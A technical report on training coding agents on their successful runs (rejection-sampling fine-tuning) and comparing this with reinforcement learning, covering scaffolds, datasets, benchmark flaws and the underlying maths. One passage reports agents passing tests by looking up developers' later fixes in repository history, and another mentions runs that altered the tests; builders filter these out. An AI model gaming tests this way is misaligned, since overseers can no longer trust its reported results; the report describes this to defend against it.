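# Training software-engineering agents on their successful runs: what rejection sampling teaches, and how it compares with reinforcement learning

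## What a coding agent does, and how it is trained

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, running commands, changing code and looking at the results, without a person choosing each step. Its standard task is to resolve a GitHub issue, a post on the code-hosting site GitHub in which a user of an open-source project reports a bug or asks for a change. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from before the issue was resolved. It must then produce a patch, which is a set of code changes that resolves the issue.

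Researchers who build such agents openly often start from an existing language model and train it further. In one common method, they have a model attempt many issues, keep the attempts that worked, and train a model to imitate them.

### One run on a GitHub issue

Django, a web framework written in Python, once had an issue titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". Django checked new usernames against a text pattern that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The fix was to replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. An agent's run on this issue might go as follows.

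1. The agent reads the issue, searches the code for `UsernameValidator` and opens the file that the search returns.
2. It writes a reproduction script, a few lines of Python that hand the validator a username with a line break at the end. The validator accepts the name, so the bug is real.
3. It edits the pattern in both of the validator classes that the issue names.
4. It runs the script again, and the validator now rejects the name. It also runs the project's existing tests, in case the change broke something else.
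5. It submits the patch, and the run ends.

This run is invented, but its order is typical. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) examined the 286 runs in which its agent, built on GPT-4 Turbo, solved the task. In every one, the agent began by either creating a file to reproduce the bug or searching for the relevant code. From the fifth turn on, the two most frequent actions were editing a file and running Python. The median successful run took 12 steps. Later coding agents have surpassed that agent's overall score of about 12.5% on the benchmark, but they kept the same loop.

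A language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the scaffold, carries out its commands. At each step the model writes a short thought and one command. The scaffold executes the command in the repository, adds the output to the text the model reads next, and prompts the model for the next step. The full record of thoughts, commands and outputs is called a trajectory, or a run.

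The scaffold also limits what the model can see and do. In SWE-agent, the file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. A search with more than 50 results returns none of them and suggests a narrower query. The scaffold rejects any edit that would introduce a serious syntax error, and the model has to try again. To save space, it shortens all but the last five outputs to a single line each. When a run had cost $4, the scaffold ended it and submitted whatever edits existed. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used the same scaffold to produce training data, with a limit of 75 steps or $2.

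OpenHands, another scaffold, gives the model a terminal and a file editor. According to the overview in *SWE-MILE* (2026), mini-SWE-agent provides only a command line, and Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. The choice of scaffold affects results a good deal. With the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18% of a 300-task benchmark and a scaffold with only the ordinary Linux shell solved 11%.

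After the agent submits its patch, a grading program applies it and runs tests that the agent never saw. One group of tests fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. A second group passed before and should still pass, which helps catch damage to other parts of the code. The patch counts as a solution only if every test in both groups passes. Running the tests requires an executable environment, which is a copy of the repository with its dependencies installed. Training on successful runs requires the same environment and tests, because the tests identify which runs succeeded.

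### Three kinds of training

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the Django issue and four of them pass the hidden tests. There are at least three ways to train on these attempts.

The simplest method is to imitate all ten runs. This is called behaviour cloning, or supervised fine-tuning when the learner is a language model. For each step in each run, training raises the probability that the model would write the same thought and command after the same history. The method treats all ten runs as good examples, including the six failures, so it makes most sense when the demonstrator rarely fails.

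Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) discards the six failures and trains the model to imitate the four successes. The filter is the only addition to ordinary imitation, and the model gets no information about what went wrong in the discarded runs. The model that produces the runs (the teacher) is often stronger than the model that learns from them (the student). In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen family on 491 successful runs from the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues did the same with 5,016 runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In self-training, the teacher and student are the same model.

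Online reinforcement learning (online RL) has the student make its own attempts throughout training. Each attempt earns a reward, here 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. Training then adjusts the student slightly towards higher reward, and the updated student makes new attempts. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning makes given outputs more likely, while RL maximises the expected reward of the model's own outputs. In GRPO, a widely used version that compares each run with the average of its group, the student also learns from the six failures, because the update makes the steps in them less likely.

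*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) illustrates the contrast, though with a synthetic counting task rather than software. Both methods had a budget of 19,200 sampled answers to the same 100 problems of mixed difficulty. RFT sampled all its answers before training began, then trained the model on the 7,961 that were correct and not duplicates. GRPO sampled 64 answers from the current model for each of 300 updates and trained it on all 19,200.

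So RFT and online RL differ in two ways: whether the model learns from failures, and whether the training data are updated as the model changes. In iterated RFT, the model trains on its successful runs, produces a new batch of runs, and trains on the successes in that batch. This updates the data but still ignores failures. Chaudhry included a version with three such rounds. When an RFT agent and an RL agent behave differently, either difference in training could be the cause, and we can't tell which by comparing only those two agents.

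### Where rejection-sampling fine-tuning comes from

The idea is older than coding agents and began outside language modelling. Researchers in robotics and control had long worked on learning from a fixed store of past behaviour, much of it poor, without new trials. One simple approach is to imitate only the good part of the store. *Decision Transformer* (2021) tried this under the name percentile behaviour cloning, which ranks recorded episodes by total reward and copies only a top share, such as the best 10% or 25%. The purpose was to test whether a more elaborate method was in effect doing the same thing. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, used filtered behaviour cloning as a baseline. For two groups of tasks they kept the top tenth of runs. In a third, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a point in a maze, a run scores either 1 or 0, so they copied only the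 successful runs. RFT applies the same rule to coding agents, using a test suite to determine which runs succeed.

The method came to language models through work on reasoning problems. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to produce the next batch. They also pointed out that the procedure approximates a simple form of RL, because a wrong answer that earns a reward of 0 contributes nothing to the update, which is the same as deleting it.

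The same paper reports that the loop stops improving once the model can't solve any new problems, because unsolved problems supply no training signal. Zelikman and colleagues got round this by showing the model the correct answer and having it reason backwards, then training on the resulting reasoning as if there had been no hint.

The name comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, kept the correct ones, and removed any that repeated another's equations. Fine-tuning on the remainder, together with the original solutions, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9% to 41.7% on the test problems. The variety of the solutions mattered more than their number. That model produced about 53 correct solutions per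 problem, but only about five distinct ones. A 33-billion-parameter model produced about 89 correct solutions per problem but fewer than three distinct ones, and it gained nothing from the procedure.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes STaR and several related methods as reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning with the negative examples removed. Pan and colleagues applied the method to software agents in SWE-Gym, and they treat "rejection sampling fine-tuning" and "filtered behavior cloning" as synonyms.

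The examples that pass the filter are much longer for software than for school problems, whose solutions take a few lines of working. A successful run in SWE-Gym averages about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). A single check at the end determines whether the whole run enters the training set, so any mistakes made along the way in a successful run are included too.

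### How to read the scores

Researchers usually measure a coding agent by its resolve rate, the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt, also written as pass@1. More generally, pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. For the SWE-Gym agent, Pan and colleagues report 20.6% at one attempt, 37.8% at eight and 42.8% at sixteen. A user can benefit from the higher figures only with some way to pick out a successful attempt. When Pan and colleagues trained a second model to choose among the same sixteen attempts, the resolve rate was 32.0%.

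Those percentages refer to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used for most results on these agents. It consists of 500 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a filtered version of the earlier SWE-bench. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three reviewers for each, and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests are still faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a detail that the issue never mentions, such as a particular function name, and others check for features that belong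 to a different issue. By that count, at least 82 of the 500 problems, about a sixth, are defective. The share among the other 362 is unknown but probably lower, because the engineers audited only problems that a strong model had trouble solving.

The second reason is contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the problems and their solutions. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. For the Django username issue, Google's Gemini 3 Flash returned both the description and the corrected pattern when given only the task's identification number.

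Scores from different studies are hard to compare even apart from this. *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research institute Epoch AI documents its own evaluations, rates the benchmark "Flawed" and notes that developers have run different subsets of it, 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly.

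A table that Yang and colleagues compiled for SWE-smith lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33.6% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 53.0% with OpenHands. The scaffold may not explain the whole gap, because two releases of the model were in use in 2024 and the table does not distinguish them.

The benchmark is still somewhat useful for comparing training methods. If a single study trains one base model in two ways and runs both versions on the same tasks in the same scaffold, faulty tests and remembered solutions should affect both scores to a similar degree. The difference between the scores then gives information about the training methods that neither score gives alone. This report uses the scores below only for such comparisons, not to measure how good an agent is at real software work.

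A resolve rate also does not measure how the agent produced its patch. The Django patch passes whether the agent reproduced the bug first or guessed, whether it ran the existing tests or skipped them, and whether it submitted promptly or repeated one command five times before submitting. RFT trains the student on all of that behaviour, because its filter checks only the final test result. Which habits does training only on successful runs teach, and do they differ from the habits that online RL produces?

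## How successful runs are collected and filtered

The builders of an RFT dataset decide which tasks the teacher attempts, how many attempts it gets, and which attempts to delete. The student is trained only on the attempts that remain. The basic procedure has changed little since SWE-Gym appeared in December 2024, but the number of successful runs has grown from a few hundred to more than 150,000, and builders differ a good deal in how much they delete.

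### From task to training example

The procedure needs tasks that come with tests. Pan and colleagues took theirs from issues that developers had already resolved, and spent about 200 hours installing the projects so that the tests would run. They ended up with 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories.

To build SWE-smith, released in April 2025, Yang and colleagues first installed a working project and then broke it, for example by asking a language model to insert an error or undo an old code change. Every change that made a passing test fail became a task, and a language model wrote an issue describing the fault. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories with about 20 hours of human work. The failing tests stay in the repository while the teacher works, so the teacher can run them, whereas SWE-bench hides such tests.

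Next, the teacher attempts each task, usually more than once. A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. When the temperature is near zero, repeated attempts are much alike, so builders raise it to get different attempts at the same task.

Then comes the test check, which removed most of SWE-Gym's data: Pan and colleagues kept 491 runs and discarded 5,557.

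Passing runs can still be excluded for other reasons, such as length. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith both limited training texts to 32,768 tokens. When Pan and colleagues reused their 491 successful runs to train the model that chooses among attempts, they dropped those over the limit and had 443 left. Builders in 2026 typically train on texts of up to about 130,000 tokens, so they lose far fewer runs. In *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a dataset from the cloud-computing company Together AI, 99% of the runs are shorter than about 91,000 tokens.

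An agent can also pass the tests by cheating. Its copy of the repository may contain the project's later history, including the developers' fix, and an agent with a command line can look it up. A student that imitates such a run learns to search for the answer. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deletes the later history before the run starts. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes finished runs that contain `git pull`, a command that fetches newer code. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) scans every command in the finished runs and removes runs that read the history in forbidden ways.

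Builders may also want to remove near-duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did in mathematics. Two thirty-step software runs are unlikely to match word for word, so builders limit how many runs can come from each task (the cap per task).

Finally, the student trains on the remaining runs, typically for three to five passes. Sometimes the runs must first be converted to the student's format. Claude and GPT-4o issue commands through a built-in tool-calling format, while the SWE-smith student writes its thought and command as tagged text. Yang and colleagues converted the teacher's runs, and report that training on the unconverted ones did not work.

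### The first two datasets

Most of SWE-Gym's successful runs came from the weaker of its two teacher models. GPT-4o produced 424 of the 491 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the other 67. Pan and colleagues ran Claude only once, on a subset of 230 easier tasks, and it solved 29.1% of them. GPT-4o solved about 8% of the same subset under the same conditions, but they ran GPT-4o many more times.

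Training on this small set raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model specialised in code, from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. Scores were still rising when all the data had been used, and Pan and colleagues say that their sampling budget, not the supply of tasks, limited how much data they had.

Yang and colleagues collected 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the SWE-smith tasks, most of them made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these attempts, 6,457 (36%) succeeded. They kept at most three successful runs per task, which left 5,016. Training on these runs raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's score by 33.4 points, to 40.2%.

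Yang and colleagues also tested whether filtering for success matters. They trained the same student on equal numbers of runs, from 100 to 1,600, drawn either from successes alone or at random from all attempts. The students trained on successes did better. This is evidence that the student doesn't gain mainly from seeing the format of a run, which failed runs show just as well.

### Why easy tasks take over

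Keeping only runs that pass the tests favours easy tasks. If the teacher makes *n* attempts at a task and succeeds each time with probability *p*, the task adds *np* runs to the training set on average. With ten attempts each, a task that the teacher solves 90% of the time contributes an average of nine runs, and one that it solves 10% of the time contributes an average of one. More attempts per task don't change that ratio, but they make the hard task more likely to appear at all.

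A cap of two runs per task lowers the ratio from nine to one to roughly two to one. The easy task then contributes two runs, and the hard task contributes about 0.9 on average, since the teacher sometimes solves it twice and sometimes never. A task that the teacher never solves contributes nothing with or without the cap.

Pan and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in an experiment separate from the 491 runs, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own successful runs. The model made 30 attempts at each of 230 tasks and produced 172 successful runs, which came from only 36 tasks. The number of runs left under each cap implies that 20 tasks supplied 150 of the 172.

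The table gives the scores of the resulting models on SWE-bench Lite, a separate set of 300 tasks.

| Cap per task | Runs in training set | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| None | 172 | 9.3% |

Pan and colleagues chose a cap of two, preferring the shorter runs when a task had more than two successes. But the difference between 9.7% and 9.3% is only about one task in 300, and the cap of three did worse than no cap for no obvious reason. The experiment is too small to establish that a cap improves the student, but it suggests that the other 110 runs added little, and training without them takes less compute.

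Yang and colleagues say they set their cap of three runs per task because they also saw repeatedly solved tasks lower the student's performance, but they give no figures. Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether easy tasks are harmful in themselves. They had a model rate the difficulty of tasks, then built four training sets of 500 successful runs each, from mostly easy to mostly hard. Students trained on these sets scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, in that order. There is no clear trend, and the easiest set did not produce the lowest score. Any harm may come from repetition, because the student sees much the same code and the same fix in many runs on one task.

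Including several successful runs of the same task seems to be tolerable. SWE-Gym's 491 runs cover 294 tasks, or about 1.7 runs per task. Pan and colleagues found that training on the full set gave a higher score than training on only one run per task, and they attributed this to the full set's larger size.

### The datasets of 2026

Much larger datasets became possible when language models took over most of the work of installing projects and open models became good enough to serve as teachers. The cloud company Nebius released one such dataset, *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, in 2025. Its 67,074 runs include 32,161 successes on 3,792 issues, an average of more than eight successful runs per solved issue.

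CoderForge uses the same teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Together AI collected 51,201 tasks from three existing sources, the largest being SWE-smith, and had the teacher attempt each task four or eight times. Of the 258,134 runs, 155,144 passed. Together AI puts the cost at $130,000. Training on the successful runs raised Qwen3-32B's score by 23.0 points, to 59.4%.

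Together AI mentions no cap on successful runs per task, and easy tasks dominate its data. The teacher solved 64.9% of the SWE-smith tasks, or about 24,000, at least once in four attempts. Those tasks supplied 89,501 successful runs, an average of 3.7 each, so the teacher must have solved roughly 70% or more of these tasks on every attempt. The remaining third of the SWE-smith tasks supplied no successful runs.

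For OpenSWE, the dataset described in *daVinci-Env*, Fu and colleagues built 45,320 tasks from 12,800 repositories. They had a teacher model, Zhipu AI's open GLM-4.7, attempt each task four times, and kept successful runs only from tasks it solved once or twice. This limits each task to two runs, but it also drops every task the teacher solved three or four times. The same rule would exclude most of CoderForge's SWE-smith runs.

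About 13,000 runs on 9,000 tasks remained. Sampling and filtering them cost about $576,000, or about $44 per run, compared with less than $1 per successful run in CoderForge. Models trained on these runs scored 62.4% with 32 billion parameters and 66.0% with 72 billion. Fu and colleagues attribute part of this success to the selection by difficulty. But their reported comparisons vary the source of the tasks, the amount of training, the model size and the scaffold, so they don't isolate the effect of that selection.

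Zhao and colleagues built Scale-SWE, a dataset of 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories. For many of these tasks, language-model agents wrote both the tests and the issue text. Four doctoral students checked a sample of 100 tasks and judged 94 valid. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, made five attempts at each of 25,000 tasks, and 71,498 runs passed, a success rate of about 57%. The student model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Training on the passing runs raised its score from 22.0% to 64.0%.

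Ahmad and colleagues filtered Open-SWE-Traces mainly by how a run went, not by whether it succeeded. They removed every run that hit the step limit, even if its patch solved the task, as well as runs that had empty patches, altered the tests, or repeatedly misused the tools. They kept failed runs without these faults. Of the 207,489 runs in the collection, 65,244 (31%) solved their task, although the paper gives a pass rate of about 40.6%. The full collection is therefore not strictly an RFT dataset, but a user can make one by keeping only the successful runs.

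The runs cover nine programming languages and come from two teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. The best student reached 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of tasks in languages other than Python, its score rose from 33.5% to 57.1%. The SWE-smith student, trained only on Python, had scored 8.4% there, up from 6.5% before training. But Ahmad and colleagues measured the Scale-SWE student, also trained only on Python, at 45.2% on the same benchmark.

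| Dataset | Teacher | Successful runs | Student | SWE-bench Verified, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% → 20.6% |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.8% → 40.2% |
| Nebius | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 32,161 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.7% → 50.3% |
| CoderForge | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 | Qwen3-32B | 36.4% → 59.4% |
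| OpenSWE | GLM-4.7 | about 13,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | not given → 62.4% |
| Scale-SWE | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,498 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.0% → 64.0% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | 65,244, plus failed runs | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 51.6% → 61.7% |

### How much of the score comes from the data

The table doesn't necessarily show that the data improved. In the best check of this, Zhao and colleagues put the SWE-Gym and SWE-smith tasks through their own procedure, with the same teacher and student as for Scale-SWE. The student scored 54.8% when trained on SWE-Gym's tasks and 54.6% when trained on SWE-smith's.

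Agents trained on runs from SWE-Gym's tasks scored 20.6% in 2024 and 54.8% in 2026. Because the tasks were the same, the 34-point rise must come from the stronger teacher, the stronger student, the larger number of runs, the longer training texts, or other changes in the set-up. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

Scale-SWE's own tasks gave 64.0%, another 9 points higher. Some of that gain may come from the number of runs, since five attempts at each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks can yield at most about 12,000, compared with Scale-SWE's 71,498. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that agents learn more from real tasks than from artificial ones, partly because SWE-smith scored slightly below SWE-Gym despite its size. That gap is 0.2 points, or one task out of 500, which is much too small to support the claim.

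The choice of student model also clearly affects the result. Nebius trained two models on the same successful runs, though for different numbers of passes. The 30-billion-parameter model improved from 25.7% to 50.3%, and the 235-billion-parameter model improved from 46.2% to 61.7%. The larger model gained less but still finished 11 points ahead.

A student model's previous training matters as well as its size. Ahmad and colleagues trained two 30-billion-parameter models, one general and one for coding, on the same part of their data. The coding model finished 7.4 points higher in the SWE-agent scaffold and 1.0 point higher in OpenHands. Their headline result partly reflects previous training, since that student was a coding model that already solved 51.6% of the tasks before they trained it. Open-SWE-Traces added about 10 points and Scale-SWE added 42, but Scale-SWE's student started at 22%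 and had much more room to improve.

It is harder to say how much the teacher contributes, because no experiment described here changes only the teacher. Yang and colleagues tried to compare SWE-smith fairly with SWE-Gym by training on 500 runs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got 28.2%, compared with SWE-Gym's 20.6%. But Claude supplied most of the successful runs in their version, while GPT-4o supplied most of SWE-Gym's, and the scaffolds also differed. Claude's runs may therefore account for part of the advantage that they attribute to their tasks.

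A teacher with a higher score does not always produce a better student. Of the two teachers in Open-SWE-Traces, MiniMax-M2.5 scores 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3.5-122B scores 72.0%. Ahmad and colleagues trained one copy of the same coding model on each teacher's runs. In the SWE-agent scaffold, the student trained on MiniMax's runs scored 56.3%, while the student trained on Qwen's scored 60.6%. The MiniMax runs include long passages of reasoning before each action, and Ahmad and colleagues suspect that a student needs more training to learn from these passages.

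The source of the tasks affects the results even when the teacher, student and procedure are the same. Fu and colleagues applied their full procedure to OpenSWE and to SWE-rebench, an earlier collection of real issues. In the SWE-agent scaffold, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.4% with OpenSWE and 50.2% with SWE-rebench. For the 72-billion-parameter student, the gap was only 2.6 points. SWE-rebench is the smaller collection, with 18,800 usable tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of task quality from that of task quantity.

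Zhao and colleagues report 64.0% for the Scale-SWE student, but Ahmad and colleagues got 59.2% when they evaluated the same model with their own set-up. That 4.8-point difference is larger than the 4.6-point spread among the best students of about 30 billion parameters trained on the four 2026 datasets, which range from 59.4% to 64.0%. These scores therefore don't show which of the four datasets is best.

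## What training on successes alone teaches

A perfectly trained RFT student would act the way the model that generated its training runs acts in its successful runs. This follows from the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Real students fall short, partly because they encounter situations that the training runs never covered.

### The loss and its target

At each step of a run, the model reads a history *h*, which is the task plus everything that has happened so far, and takes an action *a*, which is a thought and a command. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history. Let μ(a | h) be the policy that produced the runs and π(a | h) the student's policy. The RFT loss is

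Training on successes alone minimizes −log π(a₁ | h₁) − log π(a₂ | h₂) − …, with one term for each step, averaged over the runs with reward 1.

Each term is the negative log-likelihood of one recorded action. It is 0 if the student was certain to take that action and grows as the action becomes less likely. The student receives the environment's outputs as part of the history but is not trained to predict them. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) applies this loss to agents that work in a terminal and notes that a run drawn twice for the training set counts twice.

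To find the policy with the lowest loss, consider one history that occurs in many of the kept runs. The loss there is lowest when the student takes each action as often as the kept runs do. The target is therefore the probability of an action given that the run went on to succeed, and Bayes' rule turns this into

π(a | h) = μ(a | h) × P(success | h, a) / P(success | h).

P(success | h, a) is the chance of passing the tests after taking action *a* and then following μ. P(success | h) is the average of that chance over the actions μ might take.

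Suppose an agent has just found the faulty validator in Django. In 40% of runs it writes a reproduction script next, and 60% of those runs succeed. In the other 60% it edits the code straight away, and 40% of those succeed. Successful runs with a script and successful runs without one each make up 24% of all runs, so half of the successful runs contain a script. The student is therefore trained to write the script 50% of the time, up from 40%, which would raise its success rate from 48% to 50%. One round of RFT makes the better choice only somewhat more common.

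*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this target never has a lower success rate than the policy that produced the runs. The improvement depends on how much the choice of action affects success. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the original policy picks each equally often. One round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement.

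The formula also limits how much one round can raise an action's probability. Since P(success | h, a) is at most 1, the probability can grow by a factor of at most 1 / P(success | h). If the teacher succeeds 80% of the time from some point on, an action it takes 1% of the time there can rise to at most 1.25%. At a 5% success rate, the same action could rise to as much as 20%. So when a strong teacher produces the runs, the student mainly learns to imitate the teacher, and the filter makes only a small correction.

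Experiments on the filter fit this picture fairly well. In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that initially scored 13.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over three repetitions, it reached 15.9% after training on 900 successful runs and 14.7% after training on 900 randomly chosen runs. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) compared each patch line by line with a reference patch instead of running tests, and varied how much overlap they required. At the scales they tried, the required overlap made very little difference to the trained model's performance.

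Repeated rounds bring the target closer to the best behaviour available. If the two success rates in the Django example stay the same, three rounds raise the share of runs with a script from 40% to 50%, then 60%, then 69%. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild conditions, such rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes takes. This may take a long time. By the same formula, it would take about 230 rounds for the policy to choose the better of Russo's two actions 99% of the time.

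The proof assumes exact probabilities, but builders have a limited number of runs. A good action that doesn't occur in any successful run is absent from the training set. In practice, progress can stall early. To avoid drift, *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, starts each round from the same base model and trains it on all the successes collected so far. It then uses online RL to get past a plateau.

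### How RFT differs from a policy gradient

Online RL raises the success rate more directly. A policy-gradient step changes the model's parameters in the direction that increases its success rate fastest. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, estimates this direction from sampled runs. For each run, it computes the parameter change that would make the run's actions more likely and multiplies that change by the run's reward, then averages over all the runs.

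When a model samples its own runs, the first RFT step points in exactly the same direction. In symbols, with ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and R for the reward of a run,

−∇(RFT loss) = average of Σ ∇log π(a | h) over successful runs

= (average of R × Σ ∇log π(a | h) over all runs) / (success rate)

= ∇(success rate) / (success rate).

The second line holds because averaging over successes alone is the same as weighting every run by its reward and dividing by the share of runs that succeed. This division changes only the length of the step. The third line holds because the parameters affect the agent's actions but not the environment's responses. Russo states the same identity.

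Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the group average in GRPO. If four of ten attempts at the Django issue succeed, the baseline is 0.4, so each success counts as +0.6 and each failure as −0.4. RFT has no baseline, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the step while the model is still the one that produced the runs. Probabilities must sum to 1, so making the successful runs more likely already makes the others less likely. At this stage the baseline mainly reduces the noise from estimating the direction with few runs.

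The two methods differ from the second step on. RFT makes several passes over the same runs, but after one step the student is no longer the model that produced them, so later steps move towards the fixed target instead of following the policy gradient. In the Django example, RFT stops at a 50% share of scripts, while REINFORCE samples new runs after every step and keeps pushing the share towards 100%. If a teacher produced the runs, even the first step does not follow the student's policy gradient.

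RFT on stale runs still maximises a lower bound on the RL objective, which here is the student's success rate. Qin and Springenberg (2025) show this in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short proof. Let *u* be a run's probability under the student divided by its probability under μ. The student's success rate is the average of *u* over the runs from μ, with failures counted as 0. RFT in effect replaces *u* with 1 + log *u*, which is never larger than *u* and equals it only when *u* is 1.

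The difference between *u* and 1 + log *u* grows as the student moves away from μ. If the student makes a successful run ten times as likely, *u* is 10, but 1 + log *u* is only 3.3. If it makes the run a tenth as likely, *u* is 0.1, but 1 + log *u* is −1.3. RFT rewards the student modestly for concentrating on one good solution and penalises it heavily for losing another, which keeps the student close to the whole range of successful runs. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the runs and report better results than ordinary fine-tuning. They tested this on mathematics and control tasks, not software.

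Training on stored failures could push the student further from μ, but it can eventually damage the model. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling as the student makes a stored failure ever less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reports that, on school mathematics, plain REINFORCE on stored runs substantially reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy as the model drifted away from the data. Online RL has this problem less, because a model rarely samples runs that it has made unlikely. RFT avoids it by leaving failures out, but changes the model less in each round.

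That disadvantage doesn't show up clearly in the one comparison on software tasks. Wang and colleagues tested RFT against KTO and OREO, two methods that also learn from stored failures. RFT reached 18.0% with 2,000 runs and OREO reached 17.0% with 1,800, while KTO also gained less than RFT. The one-point gap between RFT and OREO is only five tasks, and the methods had different numbers of runs, so this is weak evidence that RFT is better. It does suggest that learning from stored failures gave no large advantage.

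RFT also gives equal credit to every step of a kept run. Plain REINFORCE does the same, since one reward at the end applies to the whole run, but it keeps sampling new runs, where useful steps can be told apart from useless ones. In RFT, an action that makes no difference to success keeps the frequency it had under μ, and one that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80% loses only about 11% of its frequency.

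In self-training, this leaves a model's harmless habits unchanged. A student model trained on a teacher's runs also learns the teacher's unnecessary steps, unless developers exclude those steps from the loss. The formula describes averages over many runs, but a training set may hold only one or two successes per task, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful fix.

### Retrying after a failure: a worked example

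The following derivation uses invented numbers. Half the tasks are easy, with a 0.9 probability of success on each try, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.2. After every try, the agent sees whether it worked. If the first try fails, the agent retries in 30% of cases, continuing until it succeeds or has made three tries in total. In the other 70%, it submits the failed patch.

With 1,000 runs on each type of task, 900 of the easy runs succeed on the first try. The agent retries in 30 of the 100 that fail, and on average 29.7 of those eventually succeed. Of the hard runs, 200 succeed on the first try. The agent retries in 240 of the 800 that fail, and on average 86.4 of those succeed. The filter therefore keeps about 930 easy runs and 286 hard ones, and about 116 of all the runs it keeps contain a retry.

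| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Easy runs that contain a retry | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Hard runs that contain a retry | 24.0% | 30.2% |
| All runs that contain a retry | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| The same, with both task types weighted equally | 13.5% | 16.7% |
| Runs that retry, among those whose first try failed | 30% | 100% |

Filtering makes retries more common within each type of task but less common overall, because easy tasks supply 76% of the filtered runs and rarely need a second try. Giving both types equal weight removes this effect, and capping the number of runs per task moves the data toward that balance.

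However, the share of training runs with a retry is a poor guide to what the student learns. The loss trains the student to predict each action from the history before it, so what it learns to do after a failed try depends on the training runs that contain one. All the runs that quit at that point failed the tests and were removed by the filter, so every remaining run with a failed try goes on to try again. In the formula, P(success | h, quit) is 0, so the target probability of quitting is also 0. A student that learned this perfectly would retry in 45% of its own runs, because the first try fails that often, even though only 9.5% of its training runs contain a retry.

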